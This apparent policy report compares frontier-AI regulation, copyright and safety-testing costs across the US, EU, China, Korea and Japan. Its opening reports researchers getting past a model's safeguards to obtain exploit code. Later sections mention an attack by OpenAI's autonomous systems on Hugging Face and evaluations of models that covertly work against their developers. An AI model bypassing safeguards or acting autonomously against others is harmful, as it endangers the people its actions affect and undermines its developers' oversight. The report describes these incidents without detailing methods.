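Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the executive order. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected cyber defenders. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access to both models too.

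The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the finding minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic is defending itself here, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check the claim because most of the models it lists were publicly available.

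The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and compute.

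The legal basis is weaker than the speed of the order suggests. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export licence. Export law covers technical information and treats giving it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But users of a model on Anthropic's servers never receive its weights, and the government had not traditionally treated remote use of models or rented chips as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January that would change this. The Harvard Law Review adds that the letter fits the existing rules poorly because it controlled the models themselves rather than particular dangerous outputs. The order ended after 18 days with these questions still open. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce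 Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none needed to.

The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similarly but less severely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release, which Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates to 9 July. The public waited 13 days longer than OpenAI had intended. This is the clearest measurement of regulatory delay for any frontier model, because OpenAI had named its intended release date. However,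 OpenAI also used the preview for more testing and might have found its own reason to wait.

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. After Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks, every other developer knew what could happen if it refused. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and Conner wrote both this article and the list of the framework's open questions, so the two pieces are not independent support for the idea. OpenAI describes its cooperation as voluntary and contrasts it with Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026).

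Just Security argues that the executive order could not have created a mandatory permit because it cites no statute that would allow one. That is a good argument about the order, but the letter to Anthropic did not depend on the order. The government has an optional review under one authority and a possible ban under another, so a developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider both. The review is therefore close to compulsory for the imagined model, which has strong hacking skills. The evidence for this is thin, though. Only one company is known to have refused a request of this kind, it was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies.

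Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because the order came after release and applied no agreed test. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private testers. If a review always takes 30 days, a developer can schedule the government's tests alongside its own and give customers a later date. It can hardly plan for a letter that arrives on a Friday evening, after customers have built products on the model.

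### State laws

California and New York add duties that are lighter but easier to understand. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. The imagined developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day of release, it must also publish a report on the model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

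New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers do not need either state's approval to release a model. Sources told Axios in September that the state laws did not cover a recent incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The imagined model needs ten times as many operations. If its training ran at a steady speed for 100 days, it would reach the threshold on day 10, and the developer would have to notify the Commission by day 24 at the latest,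 long before release.

The developer then tests the model itself, including with simulated attacks. It must reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It must also write technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data, which raises copyright and privacy issues. Developers who have signed the EU's code of practice send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by about the time of release. None of them needs permission to release, and the law sets no waiting period.

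For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

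An EU amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the law. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These delays help companies that build a hiring tool on the imagined model but don't change the developer's duties. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, warned its members against reading the amendment as a general slowdown in enforcement.

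Under new transparency rules, a developer that runs a chatbot must also tell people that they are dealing with AI and mark generated content so that software can recognise it. Reed Smith notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model. This makes the regime simpler for large developers, which do not have to deal with the authorities of up to 27 countries over the same chatbot.

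### China

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public more than the models behind them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion, as any general chatbot can, the company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company submits its documents to the regulator's provincial office, which examines them before the national office does.

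A technical standard from February 2024 sets pass marks for models. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subversion, discrimination and leaks of business secrets. It then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it should not answer. A third set contains questions it should answer, though they touch on sensitive subjects such as China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. Developers therefore cannot pass by having the model refuse everything political. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept most of these requirements.

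These tests take almost no account of the imagined model's hacking ability. The 2024 standard urges developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malware and biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. A developer could meet every numerical threshold with a model that writes working exploits. When Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in August, it went beyond the filing rules.

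The Measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, and uploading open weights to a foreign download site is arguably outside their scope. A laboratory can therefore publish its weights worldwide and file its Chinese chatbot separately. Companies in China that build an app on an already filed model complete a shorter registration.

The Measures set no deadline for the regulator's decision. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 168 days later. Much of that wait was because the government was still writing the rules, which took effect only two weeks before the opening. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, so filing had become routine, although the regulator does not publish how many applications it turned down. The pace of releases in 2026 also suggests that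 filing rarely delays the release of model weights. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June and presented GLM-5.3 by mid-August.

Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases of failing to stop forbidden content. A company that breaks the rules can also have its service suspended, which is a bigger threat to a large developer.

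### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law in form but carries much smaller fines. Its safety duties begin at 10²⁶ training operations, and the government can also consider how advanced and risky the model is. The imagined developer would have to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. It would not need approval to release the model. The ministry can order it to stop a violation, but the largest fine is 30 million won, and the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjust.

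Japan goes further in this direction. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines, and the government can only investigate, give guidance and name companies publicly.

### Strict, free and unburdened

The EU requires the most documents from developers and sets the largest fines, while federal law in the United States requires almost nothing. The common ranking, in which the EU is strict, the United States is free and China places no burden on its developers, is therefore roughly right about duties on paper in the EU and the United States.

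The order changes if the three are ranked by waiting time. The EU has no mandatory wait, while the American government delayed one leading model by 13 days and took another off the market for 19. China is the only one of the three that openly requires a company to get clearance from a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public, but this burden is mostly political censorship, and developers can avoid much of it by publishing weights abroad. The United States is now probably the strictest of the three before the release of a dangerous closed model, but it is among the loosest for a dangerous open one.

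Ranking the jurisdictions by predictability gives yet another order. South Korea is more predictable than the EU, China or the US, partly because so little is at stake there. A developer in the EU can read the thresholds, duties and maximum fines in advance, but cannot yet know how the Commission will use its four-month-old powers or what reduction of risk it will accept as sufficient. A developer in China knows the pass marks but not when the decision will come. A developer in the US can look up California's requirements, but the federal thresholds are secret, and the one order to withdraw a model came without a published standard.

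At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy authority unexpectedly ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks. Fable 5 was unavailable for less time, but worldwide.

### Late arrivals in Europe

Companies have released several well-known AI products later in the EU than elsewhere:

| Product | First release | EU release | Days later | Main legal issue |
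|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 | Privacy |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 | None named |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 | Competition law |
| Meta's assistant Meta AI | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 540 | Privacy |

The day counts overstate how much EU law delayed these releases. Bard first opened only in the United States and Britain, and most other countries got it on 10 May, 64 days before the EU. Sora was also late in Britain, which had left the EU years before. Apple attributed its delay to the EU's competition rules for large platforms, but its March update also added French, German and other European languages, and Europeans could already use the features in English on their Macs.

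All four products reached the EU before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, so none of the delays can be evidence about those duties. All four were also late, and a list of products that arrived on time would be far longer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on the same day, 1 July 2026. A fair estimate of the AI Act's effect would need release dates for every major model in the EU and in similar countries outside it, and nobody seems to have published such an estimate for the period since August 2025.

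The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018, is the best-studied precedent. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that just after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside companies for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. The market for these services became 17% more concentrated because websites mostly dropped the smaller companies. Both effects had faded by the end of 2018.

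These studies measured exit and market share, not product delays. They suggest that compliance costs hurt small companies most. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to a handful of very large developers, which can spread the cost of a compliance team over billions in revenue. A collapse like the one among small apps is therefore unlikely among frontier developers. It is more plausible among start-ups that build high-risk systems, and the EU has just given them more time to comply.

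### What a 30-day review costs the leader

On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier. If an American laboratory finishes a model on day 0 and releases it at once, and a Chinese laboratory publishes an equally good model on day 93, the American laboratory has a public lead of 93 days. A 30-day review before release would shorten that lead by 32%, to 63 days. A month earlier the gap was only 64 days, and the same review would have used almost half of it.

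| Wait before public release | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of a 64-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6's preview) | 14% | 20% |
| 14 days (what some in the industry wanted) | 15% | 22% |
| 30 days (the order's maximum) | 32% | 47% |
| 43 days (30-day review, then a 13-day preview) | 46% | 67% |
| 90 days (the May draft) | 97% | all of it |

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The table's sales figures give that warning some support, especially for the 90-day draft, but they are upper estimates of the harm. A developer that would have spent 20 of the 30 days on its own tests loses only 10 days. If every model waits 30 days, the public lead stays 30 days shorter rather than shrinking by another 30 days with each release. Chinese rivals also cannot train on a model's outputs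 until they can use it, so their own model might arrive later.

A review may already have shortened the 93-day lead. Claude Fable 5.1, the model from which the lead is measured, reached that level around 1 September, when the framework was a month old and Anthropic had promised the government early access. If Anthropic held the model back for 30 days, the lead would have been 123 days without a review, so the review cut it by 24%.

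The laboratory's internal lead stays at 93 days in all these cases if its researchers can use the finished model while the government tests it. The August framework may prevent this, because it limits employees' access during the review. A complete ban on staff access would cut the internal lead to 63 days as well. How strict the limits are in practice is unknown, but they could affect research speed more than the release date does.

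## Rules on training data

Rules on training data apply while a developer is still collecting the text, pictures and recordings to train a model, whereas a government review starts once the model exists. A frontier model learns from trillions of tokens. Authors and publishers own the copyright in much of that text, and some of it describes identifiable people, so a developer has to consider both copyright and privacy law.

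### Where a developer can break the law

Copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it. A developer copies works when it downloads and stores them, and again when it loads them into its computers' memory during training. The trained weights mostly contain statistical patterns, but a model can also memorise passages and reproduce them for users almost word for word. Courts can judge collection, training and output separately, so a developer may have the right to train on a book and still owe money for how it got the book.

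In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that the American start-up ROSS Intelligence had unlawfully used 2,243 headnotes in training its search engine for lawyers (Judge Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). Headnotes are short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judges' opinions, and based the questions on thousands of headnotes. The court ruled against ROSS even though its engine showed users only passages from the opinions, which have no copyright.

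Courts disagree about whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this was unlawful copying. A week earlier, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. Both were first-instance rulings.

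Privacy law protects the people described in the data, regardless of who owns the text. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis both to collect personal data and to train on it, even if the data is already public.

### Copyright in four jurisdictions

| | United States | European Union | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for training without permission | Fair use, case by case | Exception for text and data mining | Exception for data analysis | No clear exception |
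| Can owners opt out? | No general right | Yes | No | Yes, under a technical standard |
| Main limit | Harm to the work's market | Lawful access | Unreasonable harm to the owner | Lawful sources |

American judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The purpose favours a developer if the use is "transformative", meaning it does something new instead of replacing the original.

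The EU and Japan added exceptions to their copyright laws several years before ChatGPT appeared. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for data mining, unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Japan's exception, also from 2019, covers commercial copying for data analysis and similar purposes, as long as the aim is not to enjoy the work. It would not cover copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis.

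China's Copyright Law lists permitted uses, and commercial AI training is not among them. The 2023 measures on generative AI require training data from lawful sources and respect for intellectual property. Under the technical standard of February 2024, developers should not collect pages whose owners have refused collection, for example through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers should avoid. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists three national standards from 2025 that cover training data or its labelling.

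Chinese courts have been more lenient than these texts suggest. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company liable because its service generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, but awarded the rights holder only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). In another Ultraman case that year, the Hangzhou Internet Court suggested that training is acceptable unless the developer aims to reproduce a work's original expression. China's burden on AI developers is therefore close to the EU's on paper but looks much lighter in practice.

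### American cases since June 2025

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated files. It had also bought printed books, cut them up and scanned them, which Alsup allowed.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the thirteen authors presented little evidence of harm to their sales. Chhabria thought training without permission would often be illegal because a flood of AI-written books could depress the market for books written by people, but he did not need this "market dilution" theory to decide the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each ruling depended on the facts of its case.

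*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The settlement covers about 480,000 books at roughly $3,100 each. The law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, so a trial could in theory have cost Anthropic from $360 million to $72 billion.

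The ROSS decision was the first by an American appeals court on AI training. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court summarized its decision much more narrowly, saying that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative. Lawyers nevertheless expect others to test the decision's reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

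The bigger test is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The defendants argue that models learn from works without reproducing them, while the publishers argue that the copying creates competing products (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Of the 56 outside briefs, 29 support the rights holders, 19 support the companies and 8 support neither (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Both sides finished their written arguments in November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and Stein has not yet ruled.

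### Privacy law and delayed training

Copyright suits have cost developers money, but none of these rulings stopped a model's training or release. Privacy regulators, however, have stopped some training. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's regulator asked it to. Meta began that training on 27 May 2025, 347 days later. X agreed in 2024 to stop using certain posts by Europeans to train its chatbot Grok. Brazil's data protection authority blocked Meta from training on Brazilians' posts for 59 days the same year.

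Each of these orders affected one source of data. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 while its European plan was still on hold, so the pause limited the models' coverage of European languages and habits more than it delayed their release.

China has a general privacy law too, in force since November 2021, while the United States has no federal equivalent. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes how Beijing has loosened some of its requirements. Since 2024, companies have been able to export ordinary personal data on up to 100,000 people, ten times the previous limit, without the usual procedures. Foreign data that companies bring to China only for processing are largely exempt. The state also opens up its own data. A national register of public datasets began trial operations in March 2025, and companies pay a fee for commercial use.

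### What data costs beside compute

Anthropic's settlement would have bought about 79,000 H100-equivalents at the Atlanta data centre's cost of $19,000 each, nearly as many as Huawei has at Horinger. Licences have cost less so far. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, and Reuters reported that Google pays the forum Reddit about $60 million a year. Some deals reach nine figures a year, according to Jernite and colleagues.

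| Data cost | Amount | Compared with Atlanta's $13 billion of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning seven million printed books, at an assumed $20 each | $140 million | 1% |
| OpenAI's News Corp licence, five years | over $250 million | 2% |
| Google's Reddit licence, if it runs for five years | $300 million | 2% |
| Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion | 12% |
| Seven million books at the settlement's price | $22 billion | 167% |

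The last row overstates the bill because many of Anthropic's files were duplicates. The price per book is plausible, though, since in 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal worth $5,000 a book for three years of AI training, with half going to the author. A duty to license every book at such prices would seriously burden even a leading laboratory, but such a laboratory could easily afford to buy a copy of each book first, which is the duty that follows from Alsup's ruling.

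A small developer is much more exposed. Suppose a start-up has raised $20 million and trained a model on 10,000 pirated books. The legal minimum of $750 per book comes to $7.5 million, and Anthropic's rate to $31 million, more than the company has. Even a company with a good defence may close before the courts rule. ROSS closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*), and the appeals court ruled five years later.

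The form of the law matters as well as its strictness. Relying on fair use costs nothing until someone sues, but then a small company has to pay for years of litigation to learn whether it was right. Japan's written exception is worth more to such a company than to Google, which can afford the lawyers. In its September 2026 brief supporting OpenAI, the US Justice Department warned that only the largest companies might be able to afford licensing, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). Small developers are divided. Some AI start-ups filed briefs on the authors' side, while the image and video companies Midjourney and Runway backed OpenAI, according to *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (PayAuthors, 2026). A start-up that has already paid for its data has a reason to want its competitors to pay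 too.

### Training under one law and selling under another

Copyright applies country by country, so a developer can largely choose the law that governs its training by choosing where to do the copying. During its London trial against Stability AI, Getty dropped its complaint about training because it had no evidence that the company had trained the model in Britain.

The EU tries to close this gap. Besides the public summary of training data, the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, says this applies wherever the training took place. That may be too confident, because the sentence about training abroad is in the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own.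 The binding article requires a policy, but the Commission or a court will have to settle whether that policy must cover pages copied outside the EU.

A developer can't easily remove a page from a model after training. It can follow European opt-outs everywhere, train a separate model for Europe, or risk breaking European rules. Developers who signed the EU's code of practice have promised to respect robots.txt. In the American litigation, by contrast, Stein's court dismissed a claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed such files, because they are "merely requests", as Kang notes. Obeying these files can reduce the quality of a developer's data as well as the quantity. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, found that robots.txt files fully blocked about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, but 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained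 sources.

These duties also apply to Chinese open-weight models. The Act exempts some open models from much of the paperwork but still requires the copyright policy and the summary. Enforcement is harder, because a fine is little threat to a laboratory that uploads its weights and earns nothing in Europe. Italy's privacy authority ordered DeepSeek's chatbot blocked in January 2025, but Italians could still download the model and run it themselves. The rules therefore burden American companies with large European sales more than their Chinese competitors.

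A court can also treat the model itself as a copy of the works it has memorised, as the Munich court did. A developer would then be liable for those works in every country where it supplies the model and the courts take this view, even if it trained the model elsewhere.

### Whether strict copyright helps China

OpenAI argued in 2025 that the United States needed fair use for AI training to keep its edge over China, as TechSpot reported. The Justice Department now agrees, arguing in a brief that obstacles to the American industry "threaten national security and give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries". According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this appears to be the first time the US government has taken a side in AI copyright cases, though the brief is only advisory. ROSS had made the national security argument in March,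 as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reported, but lost.

Chinese laboratories do face less pressure in practice. DeepSeek said in a 2024 paper that it had trained a model on about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over downloading books from similar libraries.

Paying for training data would slow a laboratory, but the estimated delay is smaller than the effect of the chip shortage on China. A laboratory that spends $13 billion a year on compute and has to divert $500 million of it to licences, well above the combined cost of the News Corp and Reddit deals, loses about 4% of its compute. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the compute-only formula for the chip gap puts the resulting lag at about 16 days. For a one-off payment of $1.5 billion from the same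 budget, the lag is 49 days. Both are noticeable parts of a 93-day lead. Japan has had one of the most permissive laws on training data since 2019 and still plays a marginal role at the frontier, so free data alone does not produce a leading laboratory.

Rights holders reply that developers can pay for the works they use. According to Constantin, a New York Times spokesperson told the press that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies". The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the court that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports the companies on fair use, answers in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the existing deals cover a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs, and that nobody can negotiate with the owners of billions of works.

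Both sides are probably right, but about different data. A laboratory can find and pay the owners of books, newspapers and large forums, and several already do, but it cannot find the author of every web page. A ruling that required payment only to the owners it can find would delay a leading American laboratory by days or weeks. A ruling that required permission for everything would be far more damaging, especially if a court also ordered developers to destroy models they had already trained. The warning about China would then deserve much more weight.

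## The cost of safety research and testing

The safety tax is the money, compute, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer, whether or not a law requires the work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, take the term from the researcher Paul Christiano, who used it for what a developer loses by deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

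### What developers give up

No leading laboratory publishes the share of its compute that goes to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes, without measuring, that 5% goes to safety research, 50% to capability research and the rest to serving customers. The best-known public promise came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share.

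For a laboratory that spends $13 billion a year on compute, using 5% of it for safety research and testing costs $650 million a year. By the compute-only formula for the chip gap, losing 5% of its compute sets a laboratory back about 20 days, and losing 25% sets it back about 115 days, more than the 93-day public lead of December 2026. The delay is shorter if the laboratory takes the chips from serving customers, and longer if it takes them all from capability research.

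Extra safety compute also has diminishing returns in Gan's model. Half of what a laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% therefore speeds up learning by only about 60%. If every laboratory had to make this increase, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Neither percentage is a forecast, because the 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement and the square root is an assumption.

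Staff costs are just as hard to find. Even a full list of employees would not be enough to calculate them, because a researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably is working on both safety and the product.

Protecting model weights from theft means restricting networks and staff access, which slows research. In 2024 the American research institute RAND described five levels of protection, the highest of which would stop theft by the most capable states. Developers do not publish what they spend on this protection. Those that release their weights openly have little left to protect afterward. Most leading Chinese laboratories do this, so they avoid much of the burden.

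The best figures on the burden of safety work are for safeguards. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that their filters against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons increased the compute needed to answer users by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A January 2026 version increased compute by only about 1%. New filters can increase the burden again, as Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 did by blocking more harmless programming requests.

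GPT-5.6 was in preview for 13 days because the government asked for a delay, but nobody has published comparable figures for the time developers add for their own tests.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do damage inside the company before release, and many risks depend on how well the company monitors it. The article's example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

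After details of that attack came out, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September, both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Gan, the accord commits the six companies to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

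Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its reports (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace and can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

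OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training. The terms of three of the assessments show how much the arrangements vary:

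| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | Subject | Limit on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to use what employees say |
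| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results on internal-only models |

Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says Transluce's access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

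The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction, because the public knows least about those models. Transluce can still give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can say publicly if redactions affected its conclusions.

Outside evaluation costs very little compared with compute. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026) and Apollo's four months at OpenAI (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) took about two and a half person-years in total. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that is $1.3 million, less than the imagined laboratory spends on compute in an hour. Outside evaluation also takes up the laboratory's employees' time and raises the risk of leaks.

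METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the compute. This protects the evaluators' independence, but others have to pay their salaries. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, equal to roughly two days of the same laboratory's compute budget.

### Who pays in each country

| | Who tests for severe risks | Public money for testing |
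|---|---|---|
| United States | Developers, nonprofits and federal agencies | Up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor |
| United Kingdom | AISI, alongside developers | About £66 million a year for AISI |
| European Union | Developers, as a legal duty | A €9 million contract in 2025 for outside help to the AI Office |
| China | Some developers and state-backed laboratories | No published total |

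Britain spends the most on a public institute relative to the size of its AI industry, and much of that money goes to testing American and Chinese models. Even so, AISI's budget is about a seventh of the $650 million that one large laboratory would spend on safety at a 5% share. Jernite and colleagues say US federal policy relies on voluntary commitments and on lawsuits after harm occurs. They also estimate that recent federal spending on evaluating new models is in the billions of dollars. If that is right, most of it must go to agencies other than CAISI. The EU makes developers pay for the tests, and the AI Office mainly needs enough experts to check the results.

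Evidence about Chinese developers is thinner and mixed. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to set up safety teams. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety tests. Also in 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models for severe risks such as hacking, biological weapons and deception.

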